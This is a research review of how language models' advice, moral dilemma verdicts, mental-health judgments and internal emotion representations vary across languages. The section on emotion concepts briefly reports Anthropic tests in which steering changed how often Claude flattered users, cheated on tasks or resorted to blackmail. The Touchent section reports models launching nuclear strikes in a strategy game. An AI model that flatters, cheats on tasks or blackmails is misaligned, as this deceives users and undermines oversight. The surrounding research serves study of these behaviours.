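The Korean example is misleading about GPT-5.5, whose native-language answers were on average less attuned than its persona answers. In nearly every model, both kinds were less attuned than plain English answers. Won and Hu's results therefore don't show that models become more sensitive to relationships when they write in another language.

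Translation may have removed some of the attunement. When the models read the question in the other language but answered directly in English, their answers were 0.12 standard deviations less attuned than ordinary English answers, compared with 0.38 when they answered in that language. The extra loss could come from writing in the other language or from translating the answer afterwards. Won and Hu checked the translated questions, and their main results held when they kept only the best translations, but they didn't do the same for the translated answers. They could estimate the loss from translation by translating ordinary English answers into Korean and back.

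The choice of action is better evidence because the models only had to pick a label. They chose confrontation 34% of the time in plain English, 32% with a persona and 29% in the native-language version. When the researchers translated the questions into another language and back into English, the figure was 35%, so changes in wording probably don't explain the drop. Nearly all of the difference between personas and native-language generation came from the Claude and GPT models. The difference was 11 points in Claude, although the two kinds of answer were almost equally attuned, so a gentler style and a less confrontational choice don't necessarily go together.

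In Japanese, Korean and Chinese, the models chose confrontation 23% of the time, compared with 28% for the matching personas. In German, Dutch and Swedish, they chose it 34% of the time, compared with 37% for the personas. This pattern would fit if the East Asian languages cued norms of avoiding open conflict more strongly than the personas did. But German, Dutch and Swedish are also closer to English, so the models may have treated questions in those languages more like English ones.

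Won and Hu didn't ask speakers of these languages what they would advise, so we can't tell whether the gentle Korean answer is more typical of Koreans than the stern one. They say their findings describe ways of prompting models, not real language communities. The findings mean that researchers shouldn't treat prompting a model in English with a Korean persona as a substitute for asking it in Korean.

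### Stigma and distress in Chinese and English

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 3 Chinese and English versions of questionnaires about mental health stigma, with 100 runs per item. They did not give the models a national or linguistic persona. Both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on most measures, which matches research that found more stigma in several East Asian settings than in Western ones. Some differences were tiny, and Qwen 3 showed no reliable difference on one scale.

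Switching from English to Chinese prompts changed GPT-4o's description of public beliefs about depression more than the attitudes it expressed as its own. On a six-point scale, its ratings of statements about what most people believe averaged 2.73 in Chinese and 2.21 in English. Its ratings of statements of personal attitude, such as that depression is a sign of weakness, averaged 1.55 in Chinese and 1.33 in English.

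The gap was even larger when GPT-4o rated statements such as "I would feel inadequate" as if it were considering therapy, averaging 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English on a five-point scale. The statements are in the first person, but GPT-4o's ratings probably describe what a person in that situation would feel. If so, the language of the prompt may have affected which person it described.

Xu and Hu also asked the models to judge how depressed the writers of social media posts were. GPT-4o's accuracy was similar in English (45%) and Chinese (43%), but it underestimated severity only in Chinese for 43 posts and only in English for 11. For Qwen 3, the numbers were 46 and 17. Both models also missed more stigmatising remarks in Chinese. Qwen 3 caught 55% in English and 44% in Chinese.

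The researchers suggest that the more stigmatising answers and the lower severity ratings reflect a shared shift in how the models evaluate mental health, but they didn't test whether one leads to the other. Machine translation from the original English may have made some posts sound milder, although the researchers checked the translations. Both models may also be worse at detecting distress in Chinese. That could be true even of Qwen 3, which by Takase and Honda's estimate was trained mostly on English text. A test using posts originally written in Chinese, with Chinese speakers judging their severity, would help separate these explanations.

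## Moral dilemmas put to models in several languages

In the footbridge dilemma, people are somewhat more willing to push the man when they read the scenario in a foreign language, though psychologists still dispute why. A multilingual model might behave similarly in a language that made up little of its training text. Researchers have considered this parallel since at least 2024, when *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* cited the human experiments as background. But a model can answer differently in two languages without showing a foreign-language effect.

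### What each explanation predicts

Suppose one model is trained mostly on English text and another mostly on Chinese text, and each answers the footbridge dilemma many times in both languages. The table gives invented percentages of answers in favour of pushing the man.

| What drives the answers | English-trained model, in English | English-trained model, in Chinese | Chinese-trained model, in English | Chinese-trained model, in Chinese |
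|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 20% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Foreignness | 20% | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| Inconsistency, original wording | 20% | 36% | 30% | 26% |
| Inconsistency, options relabelled | 34% | 22% | 20% | 28% |

As in the tests of GPT and ERNIE, a cultural effect should shift both models' answers the same way in Chinese, while a foreign-language effect should shift them in opposite directions. The English-trained model would give the same answers in either case, so a researcher who tested only that model couldn't tell which effect caused them.

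The calculation used for the footbridge experiment also applies here, with *F* as the effect of a less familiar language and *S* as the effect of Chinese. *F* is 0 and *S* is 15 in the culture row, and these values are swapped in the foreignness row. The inconsistent case has no stable effect. With its original wording, *F* is 10 and *S* is 6, which could be mistaken for a modest foreign-language effect, but relabelling the options changes *F* to −10 and *S* to −2.

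Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes research at Saarland University that gave models moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The models' choices could change when the options had labels like "(A)" instead of "Case 1".

Even if a model's answers differ consistently between its stronger and weaker languages, the difference could come from guessing in the weaker one, as it could with people. Researchers could check for this by also asking a question with a clear answer, such as how many people will die if nobody acts.

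### The language of the dilemma and the language of reasoning

A model that gets a dilemma in Chinese usually reasons about it in Chinese too, so the language of the dilemma or the language of the reasoning could change its verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two separately, using 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

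Li and colleagues tested 13 models, but only nine of them in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini didn't reason in Chinese when told to, and two other models don't produce separate reasoning text.

Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the share of "behaved badly" verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas by an average of 7.16 percentage points, and changing the story language moved it by 3.46. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same (6.88 and 3.34). The abstract describes this as about twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts, not variances. The shifts differed widely between models, with the reasoning language moving Ernie's verdicts by more than 20 points and neither language moving Claude's by as much as 3.

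The two-to-one ratio disappears when we count individual verdicts that changed. In every model, changing the reasoning language flipped at most 1.15 times as many verdicts as changing the story language, and on the Chinese dilemmas four models flipped clearly more when the story language changed. The two measures can differ because opposite changes cancel out in the overall share. If translating 100 stories turns ten verdicts from "behaved badly" to "did nothing wrong" and eight the other way, eighteen verdicts have changed but the overall share has moved by only two percentage points. The reasoning language seems to push verdicts more consistently in one direction, while many of the changes from the story language cancel out, as they would if the models were merely inconsistent.

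Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. Li and colleagues compare this to bilingual people, who judge more leniently in a foreign language. If the same effect occurs in models, a model that is strongest in Chinese should be more lenient in English. Four of the nine models come from Chinese companies, but the average shift can't show whether they were more lenient in English. Even these models may have learned mostly from English, as Takase and Honda estimated for Qwen 3. In that case, a cultural effect and a foreign-language effect would both make all nine models more lenient in Chinese. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Chinese in particular makes models lenient or any language other than English would.

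Other explanations are possible. To get reasoning in Chinese, Li and colleagues used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which sets a persona as well as a language. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the differences without removing them. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation. Some models, especially the Chinese ones, often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. When the analysis included only models that usually followed it, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2 to 1.62.

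The models became more lenient overall, but the considerations that mattered most to their verdicts, such as harm or loyalty, changed little. The rankings of these considerations correlated at 0.88 on average across language conditions. Being more lenient is different from being more willing to sacrifice one person for five, which these everyday quarrels don't test.

### A nuclear strike in four languages

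In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a fictional country in a strategy game. The country could destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. The table shows how often four of the models launched a nuclear strike when their country was already winning comfortably, with about 30 runs per language.

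| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Testing four languages helps because, if only foreignness mattered, the three languages other than English should all change the results in the same direction. But Gemini Pro launched much less often in Japanese than in English, and it launched every time in the other two languages. The lower launch rate in Japanese is also the opposite of what we would expect if a less familiar language made a model more detached.

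Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. This cultural explanation is plausible, though none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. It also doesn't cover the five of nine models that showed no language effect, though four of those launched nearly every time in any language, which left little room for one.

Touchent then varied the prompt language and reasoning language separately for Claude Sonnet. With an English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The reasoning language again mattered more than the prompt language. The English prompt was otherwise the same in both conditions, so the translation of the scenario can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%. But the instruction to reason in a particular language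 also affects the results. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, nearly as large a change as switching the reasoning to Japanese.

Moral language in the written reasoning may help explain how this works. In the English runs without that instruction, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 answers that used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 that didn't. However, Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and a model that is going to hold back may simply write more about morality.

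### Whether the verdicts match those of local people

If using a language also means adopting its speakers' moral outlook, a model's answers in Hindi should agree with Hindi speakers' judgments. Farid and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers with judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

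Translation can't explain these gaps, because the dilemmas and judgments in this set were native to each language. The models probably handle Hindi less well, though Hindi speakers may also have disagreed more, which would make the majority's view harder to predict. Using Chinese gave the models no advantage on dilemmas from China with Chinese judgments. They scored highest in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

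The models' reasoning varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used a Llama model to label the ethical theories in explanations by Qwen 3.5 27B, the most accurate of the 13 models. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where rule-based reasoning was. An expert's labels for 40 of the explanations mostly matched the Llama model's. But these labels describe only one model, so they are limited evidence that models in general reason alike across languages.

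The exception goes against a foreign-language effect. The models agreed least with people in Hindi, so it is plausibly the least familiar of the six languages, yet their explanations were also the least utilitarian in Hindi. Dias Costa, by contrast, expects people to lose rule-based reasons first in a less familiar language. Farid and colleagues connect the Hindi result with an emphasis on duty in South Asia. That may be right, but the same emphasis did not make the models' verdicts agree with those of Hindi speakers.

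In an earlier study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) covered far more languages, using Google Translate to translate 460 scenarios into 107 languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, which differ in features such as age, sex or number. They compared the choices of 19 models with about 40 million human judgments from an earlier online experiment. Few models matched people well overall. The match varied by language, but it was about as good in minor languages as in major ones.

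This counts against the idea that models judge worse in every unfamiliar language, but it is weaker evidence about the direction in which their judgments differ from people's. A model that spares the young 10 points more often than people do in English and 10 points less often in Swahili is equally far from people in both languages. The scenarios also resemble the switch dilemma more than the footbridge dilemma, since nobody has to push anyone, and people show little or no foreign-language effect in the switch dilemma.

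Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o-mini survey questions instead of dilemmas. They asked whether acts such as abortion, political violence and cheating on taxes can be justified, in the languages used for the survey in each country. The model's answers varied considerably by language and matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers differed less between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries and the rest than the survey responses did.

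The language of the question changed GPT-4o-mini's answers but did not reproduce the differences between countries. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost completely in every language, while its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. Its answers on abortion and divorce stayed close to the range typical of WEIRD countries. Vicario and colleagues interpret negative differences as stricter on abortion and divorce but as more accepting on the death penalty and suicide, so it is unclear whether the model's answers on abortion and divorce were stricter or more permissive than local opinion outside those countries.

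Some of this variation may come from what a scenario leaves out. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages. The ratings differed most between languages when a scenario only hinted at institutions. When the scenario stated the same details explicitly, the differences fell to about the level found in scenarios with no institutions. A model asked a question in Thai may assume a Thai court or police force, and could then give a different verdict because it is judging a different case.

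### Comparisons with second-language users

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) compares answers from ChatGPT and Claude with those of 1,675 Persian–English bilinguals from earlier studies. Its introduction likens AI systems to people using a second language because both may be emotionally distant and favour utilitarian choices.

The study's design can't support that likeness. The article says the models received the "original wording" of the dilemmas but not whether that was Persian or English. It also doesn't compare each model's answers in two languages, so it has no foreign-language condition for the models. For the rated dilemmas, it gives one rating per model for each option. Answers can also change between versions of the same model. According to *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 agreed on only 70.6% of moral choices, and ChatGPT 4 and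 5 on 82.4%.

The results don't suggest a close resemblance either. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge, while 37% of people answering in Persian and 35% of those answering in English would have pushed him. Torturing a kidnapper to find missing children got the lowest moral rating from 32.5% of people answering in Persian and 23.5% of those answering in English. ChatGPT also gave it the lowest rating and Claude the next lowest, so both were closer to the stricter first-language answers. But both models would take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, so they weren't consistently rule-based. The researchers suggest that safety training explains some of the refusals to endorse killing or harm.

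*Cross-Linguistic Moral Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers in English and Korean, and likens its results to the effect seen in people. The model was given six choices between two ways of dividing money, each 100 times in English and 100 times in Korean. In five of the six choices, the answers differed between the languages by 9 to 56 percentage points. The largest difference came when the model could either take $700 and leave the other person $200, or have both get $600. It took the $700 in 92% of the Korean runs and 36% of the English ones.

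Someone who judged by total benefit would choose $600 each, because that adds $300 to the total. Korean made the model less utilitarian in this case. It made the model more utilitarian in another, where the model could give the other person an extra $350 at no cost to itself. Neither culture nor foreignness obviously explains both shifts, and an experiment with only one model couldn't separate the two explanations. Giving the model professional personas, such as a sociologist or an engineer, reduced the average gap between the languages from 25 points to 9.

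### Framing and risk

Using a foreign language also seems to weaken framing effects and loss aversion in people. No study appears to have tested either claim directly in language models. A good test would give the same problem, in gain and loss versions, to models whose strongest languages differ.

The closest example is a scenario in Payne (2025), *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*. Models chose whether to negotiate, match the other side's moves or escalate in a border dispute. The riskier options offered larger benefits with lower probability, so all three had the same expected value. One version described possible gains and the other possible losses. Payne wrote the scenario in English and repeated it in French, with 25 runs per version. The table shows how much more risk each model took in the loss version, on a scale where negotiating scores 0 and escalating scores 2.

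| Model | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.24 | −0.16 |

The framing effect was smaller in French every time, as the human experiments predict. Almost all of the difference came from the gain version, where the models chose one of the riskier options 60% of the time in French and about 33% in English. In the loss version they did so about 75% of the time in both languages. The gain version could also produce this result if its French translation were slightly more combative than the English. In English, the framing effect also varied greatly between scenarios and reversed in one about changing careers, so a difference between languages in a single scenario is weak evidence. Payne included no model trained mainly on French.

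Pantana, Castello and Torre (2024), in *Examining Cognitive Biases in ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 through Human Evaluation*, gave the two models a framing problem in Italian, English and Spanish. The correct answer was that two differently worded situations were the same. About two-thirds of the people they asked got it right, but neither model ever did in any language. Using a foreign language therefore didn't remove the bias, and the test couldn't detect whether it made the bias worse. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that ChatGPT simulated the risk attitudes of people in Nanjing and Hong Kong less accurately in Chinese than in English, though this result concerns accuracy more than framing.

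Framing effects could be weaker in a less familiar language for reasons unrelated to emotion. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 rated a medicine 5 out of 7 when the description was positive and 4 when it was negative. The paper suggests that framing effects come partly from associations between words, which are stronger in a native language. A model might have fewer or weaker associations in a language that was less common in its training data. If a crossed test found smaller framing effects in that language, it would show that the human pattern can arise without a loss of feeling, though a loss of feeling might still cause it in people.

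## How models represent emotion across languages internally

A model that gives gentler advice in Korean than in English might have different emotion concepts in the two languages, or it might use the same concepts differently. Its written answers can't show which. Researchers can look for evidence in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, by checking whether the same pattern represents anger in all its languages.

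### Finding an emotion direction

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 480 short descriptions of events without emotion words. They told a small Llama model to respond to each one with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn, and recorded its activations, a list of numbers, at every layer. They then subtracted from each list the average of the six lists for the same event, which removes what the six have in common, such as the topic. They averaged what remained of the anger lists across all the events to get a direction for anger.

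A direction found this way might accompany angry text without helping to produce it. To test this, researchers add the direction to the model's internal activity while it runs, which is called steering. Wang and colleagues removed the instruction about emotion, added a direction at ten of the model's layers, and got the intended emotion in 91% of responses to new events.

Researchers compare directions from two languages by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model computed only two numbers for each text, with these invented averages.

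| Language | Joyful texts | Sad texts | Average of both | Joy direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Spanish | (4, 9) | (2, 5) | (3, 7) | (1, 2) |

The joy direction is the joyful average minus the average of both emotions. To find the cosine between the two directions, we multiply their corresponding numbers and add the results (2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4), then divide by the product of their lengths (√5 × √5 = 5), which gives 0.8.

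Without the subtraction, English joy would have a cosine of 0.89 with Spanish joy, but also 0.87 with Spanish sadness, because all the original averages point in broadly the same direction. After the subtraction, the cosines are 0.8 and −0.8.

If a neutral Spanish text is at (3, 7), adding the English joy direction moves it to (5, 8). That is 80% as far towards Spanish joy as the Spanish joy direction would move it. The rest of the movement is perpendicular to the Spanish direction and could change something other than joy.

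Real models compute thousands of numbers at each layer. With 4,096 numbers, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.16 can reflect a real, though weak, similarity. But a model's activity isn't random, and unrelated texts can produce similar activity, so researchers also need to know how similar unrelated directions are in the same model.

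### Concepts that several languages share

Much of the debate about shared concepts goes back to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). *Do Llamas Work in English?* studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with *fleur* and a blank for its Chinese translation. A model normally turns only its last layer's numbers into a prediction. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to do the same with every earlier layer.

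The first half of the layers gave no sensible word. Around the middle, the English word "flower" became likely, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more likely than "flower" only near the last layer. A similar English stage appeared when the answer was in German, French or Russian.

Llama 2 is now an old model, but *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found much the same in later work on French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Words that carried the meaning of a sentence passed through a stage close to English. Steering also worked better with directions computed from English text than from text in the language the model was reading and writing.

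The logit lens shows what a layer's activity resembles but doesn't show how that activity affects the model's output. Activation patching tests this by copying activity from one run of a model into another and checking how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used activation patching on translation prompts and concluded that models represent concepts independently of language.

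Anthropic's circuit tracing found shared patterns for smallness and oppositeness in English, French and Chinese, but TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that other features marked the language of the question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper on that work, describes a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits. By its account, Claude 3.5 Haiku makes more use of the language-independent kind than a smaller model does.

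The full title of *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) ends with the answer "Everywhere". The usual finding, as the paper describes it, is by contrast that the language-specific parts are at the two ends of the network and the shared concepts are in the middle.

### What "thinks in English" would mean

*LinguaMap* (2026) sums up the evidence of an English stage as an "English-thinking" phenomenon. Taken literally, this would mean that a model translates a question into English, works out the answer and translates it back. The model could then lose distinctions that English doesn't make. For example, a Russian question about *zavist'* (envy) might reach the middle layers as a question about jealousy, and the model could reply with *revnost'*, the wrong word.

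Wendler and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The logit lens can make the literal reading look better supported than it is, because it can express a layer's activity only as words. A concept that belonged to no language would still appear as a word in one of them, most likely English.

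The phrase also doesn't refer to a model's written reasoning. When Li and colleagues told models to reason in Chinese instead of English, some of the models' moral verdicts changed. That would be surprising if all the important steps happened in English anyway.

Wendler and colleagues point out that even a mild lean towards English could matter for emotion. A model that learned about shame mostly from English text may bring English associations into its Japanese answers. To learn which associations its concept of shame has, researchers would have to check which situations activate the concept, because its closeness to the English word isn't enough to identify them.

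A code-switching study gives further reason to doubt that a model converts everything into English. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models factual questions that mixed English with one of nine other languages. For example, "Who wrote" might be in English and the title *Pride and Prejudice* in Korean, or the reverse. They measured how similar the model's activity for the mixed question was to its activity for the all-English version, then subtracted its similarity to the version entirely in the other language.

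The difference averaged +0.25 when English supplied the grammar and −0.32 when the other language did. This split was strongest in roughly the last third of the layers. It also appeared when Spanish replaced English in the comparison, so a bias towards English doesn't fully explain it.

Park and colleagues conclude that the activity follows the language that supplies the grammar. This is a little too strong, because the two kinds of mixed-language question also differ in how many words come from each language. The difference in activity remained when they compared questions with a more even mix. But when they kept the words the same and changed only their order, the language of the words determined which language the activity was closer to, and the grammar affected only how much closer. Either way, the models' activity reflects the language of the text. The questions were about facts, so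 the study can't show whether emotional associations also change with the language.

### How similar emotion directions are

Published measurements of how similar models' representations of emotion are across languages range from very high to very low. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied models from the Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. They compared the models' internal activity on neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions with their activity on eight collections of human writing in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. For the same emotion, the average cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, and it was barely higher for English than for the other languages.

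Reichman and colleagues take this as evidence of a universal emotional space, but high scores for matching emotions are weak evidence unless different emotions score lower. In the invented example, English joy and Spanish sadness had a cosine of 0.87 before the subtraction. Better evidence is that simple classifiers identified the emotion from this activity about equally well in English (39% to 47% of the time) and in other languages (40% to 45%), though these rates are above chance but not high.

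Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, looked for a single direction for valence, or how pleasant something is. They wrote nine very short stories, such as one about a driver who cuts you off and laughs, and generated 50 paraphrases of each. They averaged the model's activity for each story and found the direction along which the nine averages differed most. A positive English film review scored higher along this direction than a negative one 83% of the time.

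The English and Spanish valence directions had a cosine of 0.47, and the Spanish and French ones 0.46. English and French had a cosine of only 0.16, so their directions were almost at right angles. Radwan and colleagues say that the languages share a substantial part of the direction but not all of it, which is fair for the pairs that include Spanish but overstates the similarity between English and French.

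The low figure could come from the method, because the biggest difference among nine stories may not be pleasantness. In French, it might have been whether a story involves another person, and the comparison would then be weak evidence about emotion. Comparing directions from two sets of English stories would show how much the cosine falls for reasons other than language.

Another result from Radwan and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. When they translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian, the directions from Qwen3-4B did no better than chance at sorting English reviews, which they attribute to a bias towards English. But the directions from mT0-base, a much smaller multilingual model, worked in all three languages, and worked better than the English one had. The method may suit some models and languages better than others.

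Even a good valence direction captures only part of what a model represents about sentiment. Removing it from Qwen's activations for English reviews and retraining a classifier lowered the classifier's score only from 0.909 to 0.907. Two languages could therefore have quite different valence directions and still share most of the information about whether a text is positive.

The directions found for arousal in different languages were nearly at right angles to each other. We can learn little about language from this, because the arousal direction hardly predicted people's ratings even for English text.

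### Shared and language-specific features

Researchers can also identify which parts of a network respond to emotion in each language. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. For each of 26 emotions, they chose up to ten words people associate with it, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy, and collected the features those words activated. They did this separately for English and Chinese.

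In Google's Gemma 2, this produced 8,249 English features and 7,947 Chinese ones, out of about 16,000 in total. Two random sets of that size would have about 4,000 features in common, so a large overlap would not by itself show that the model shares emotion concepts between the two languages.

Wu and colleagues report that the features predicted people's ratings of words for pleasantness and arousal well in both languages, with some patterns common to both and others specific to one. They also found that maps of the emotion words were ordered by pleasantness and arousal, but this is weaker evidence because the method used the emotion labels to arrange the words. Grouping the joy words together and the anger words together would be expected to produce some ordering by pleasantness.

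The paper's title goes beyond these results. A feature that predicts how pleasant people find a word captures something about the word, but sharing an emotion with those people would require more.

Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, studied individual neurons in XLM-R, the older model that Havaldar and colleagues used for their emotion maps. They gave Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian text to a version trained on English sentences to label emotions. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons passed a threshold for an emotion in all four languages, and about 35% did so in only one. Shared neurons were more common for fear and joy than for love.

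The gap between language-specific neurons (35%) and shared ones (15%) may partly reflect how the two groups are defined. A neuron counts as shared if it passes the test in all four languages, and as language-specific if it passes in exactly one. If every neuron had a 30% chance of passing in each language, independently of the others, 41% would pass in exactly one language and fewer than 1% would pass in all four. Chance could therefore explain much of the language-specific share, but probably not the shared one.

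Japanese had 98 language-specific neurons and Arabic had 111, while Slovenian had 13. Singh and colleagues suggest that Slovenian relies more on shared representations because it is more similar to English. But the model was only moderately good at labelling emotions in any of the four languages, and it was worst in Arabic, so some of the Arabic-specific neurons may reflect its mistakes rather than an Arabic way of expressing anger. The researchers didn't switch any neurons off, so we don't know whether the shared ones help the model label emotions.

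*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes using a pattern of activity that makes a model label emotions, and finds that a pattern from one language also works in others. Models therefore seem to recognise emotions using mechanisms shared across languages, though a model could recognise anger the same way in every language and still express it differently.

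### Weaker steering in Hindi

If emotion is less firmly represented in a language with little training text, steering a model toward an emotion might work less well in that language. Reichman and colleagues trained a small add-on network for each emotion to shift a model's activity so that it names that emotion when asked about a text. The table shows how often the steering worked in French texts for children and in Hindi short stories.

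| Target emotion | Llama 3.1, French | Llama 3.1, Hindi | Ministral, French | Ministral, Hindi | OLMo 2, French | OLMo 2, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 100% | 100% | 66% | 30% | 100% | 53% |
| Happiness | 97% | 51% | 86% | 10% | 98% | 28% |
| Fear | 83% | 33% | 99% | 55% | 86% | 35% |
| Anger | 64% | 59% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| Envy | 100% | 99% | 100% | 52% | 98% | 71% |
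| Excitement | 96% | 58% | 95% | 10% | 89% | 45% |
| All nine labels | 92% | 67% | 94% | 46% | 97% | 66% |

Emotions were harder to produce in Hindi overall in all three models. Happiness was the hardest on average, and fear was harder than envy in two of the three. Reichman and colleagues single out envy and excitement as difficult in Hindi and list fear among the emotions that steer well even in languages with less text, but their results support only the claim about excitement.

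Llama's 33% rate for fear in Hindi reflects the steering more than the language, so we shouldn't conclude that these models have a weak concept of fear in Hindi. The rate was 100% when steering used 2 or 3 dimensions of the emotional space, 81% with 20, 6% with 25, and 33% with 40. The kind of text matters too, since Llama's overall rate for English Reddit comments was also 67%.

Other languages with little training text show a similar weakness. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) steered three models towards positive or negative writing in 11 languages. Some of the models still wrote a lot of neutral text, particularly in Hausa and Sundanese. Directions built from word lists in several languages helped most in languages with less training text. Schut and colleagues found English directions more effective, but they tested only languages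 with plenty of training text, so both findings could be right.

Neutral writing in Hausa looks a little like the weaker emotional resonance of a bilingual's second language. To support that comparison, researchers would need to know whether steering in Hausa is weak in general or especially weak for emotion, just as Toivo and Scheepers compared arousing words with calm ones. They could also steer something less emotional, such as the use of metaphor. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) successfully steered figurative language in six languages and found that the steering directions for those languages had effective parts in common.

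### Emotion concepts that affect behaviour

The strongest evidence that emotion directions affect what a model does comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the April 2026 paper by Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then found a direction for each emotion using much the same subtraction as Wang and colleagues. The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, their activity changed when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller instead of a safe one, even though only the number in the sentence differed.

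The researchers then asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and scored each activity based on how often Claude preferred it. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while Claude read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. Emotion directions also affected how often Claude flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests.

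None of these tests compares languages, but one result weakly suggests that the directions are not specific to English. When the researchers converted the "surprised" direction into words, the top five included 震, a character found in Chinese words for shock. This doesn't show that strengthening the direction would change Claude's choices in the same way, or as much, in Chinese as in English.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that open-weight models from Google, Mistral and Meta also organise emotions by pleasantness and arousal. Repeating Anthropic's preference test on one of these models in several languages would be a natural next step.

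### One direction, different answers

Shared emotion directions are compatible with all the behavioural test results about language. Suppose a model has the same shame direction in English and Japanese. A question about failing an exam might activate it more strongly in Japanese, because Japanese texts about failure mention shame more often. The model could then write about shame in Japanese and disappointment in English without having two concepts of shame.

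The difference could also arise later, if the same level of activity leads to a strong word in one language and a mild one in another, depending on which words are common in the training text. Post-training might also have taught the model to tone down certain feelings only in English. Similarly, bilinguals who recognise an emotion equally well in both languages may still express it more freely in one.

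Subtracting each language's own average makes the directions comparable, but it can also hide a difference in emotion. In the invented example, the Spanish average was (3, 7) and the English average was (3, 3). The extra 4 might only mark the text as Spanish. But the second number is also part of the joy direction in both languages, so the model might instead be representing all the Spanish texts as more joyful. The subtraction removes the gap in either case. A cosine of 1 would then show that the model distinguishes joy from sadness in the same way in both languages, not that it represents their texts as equally joyful.

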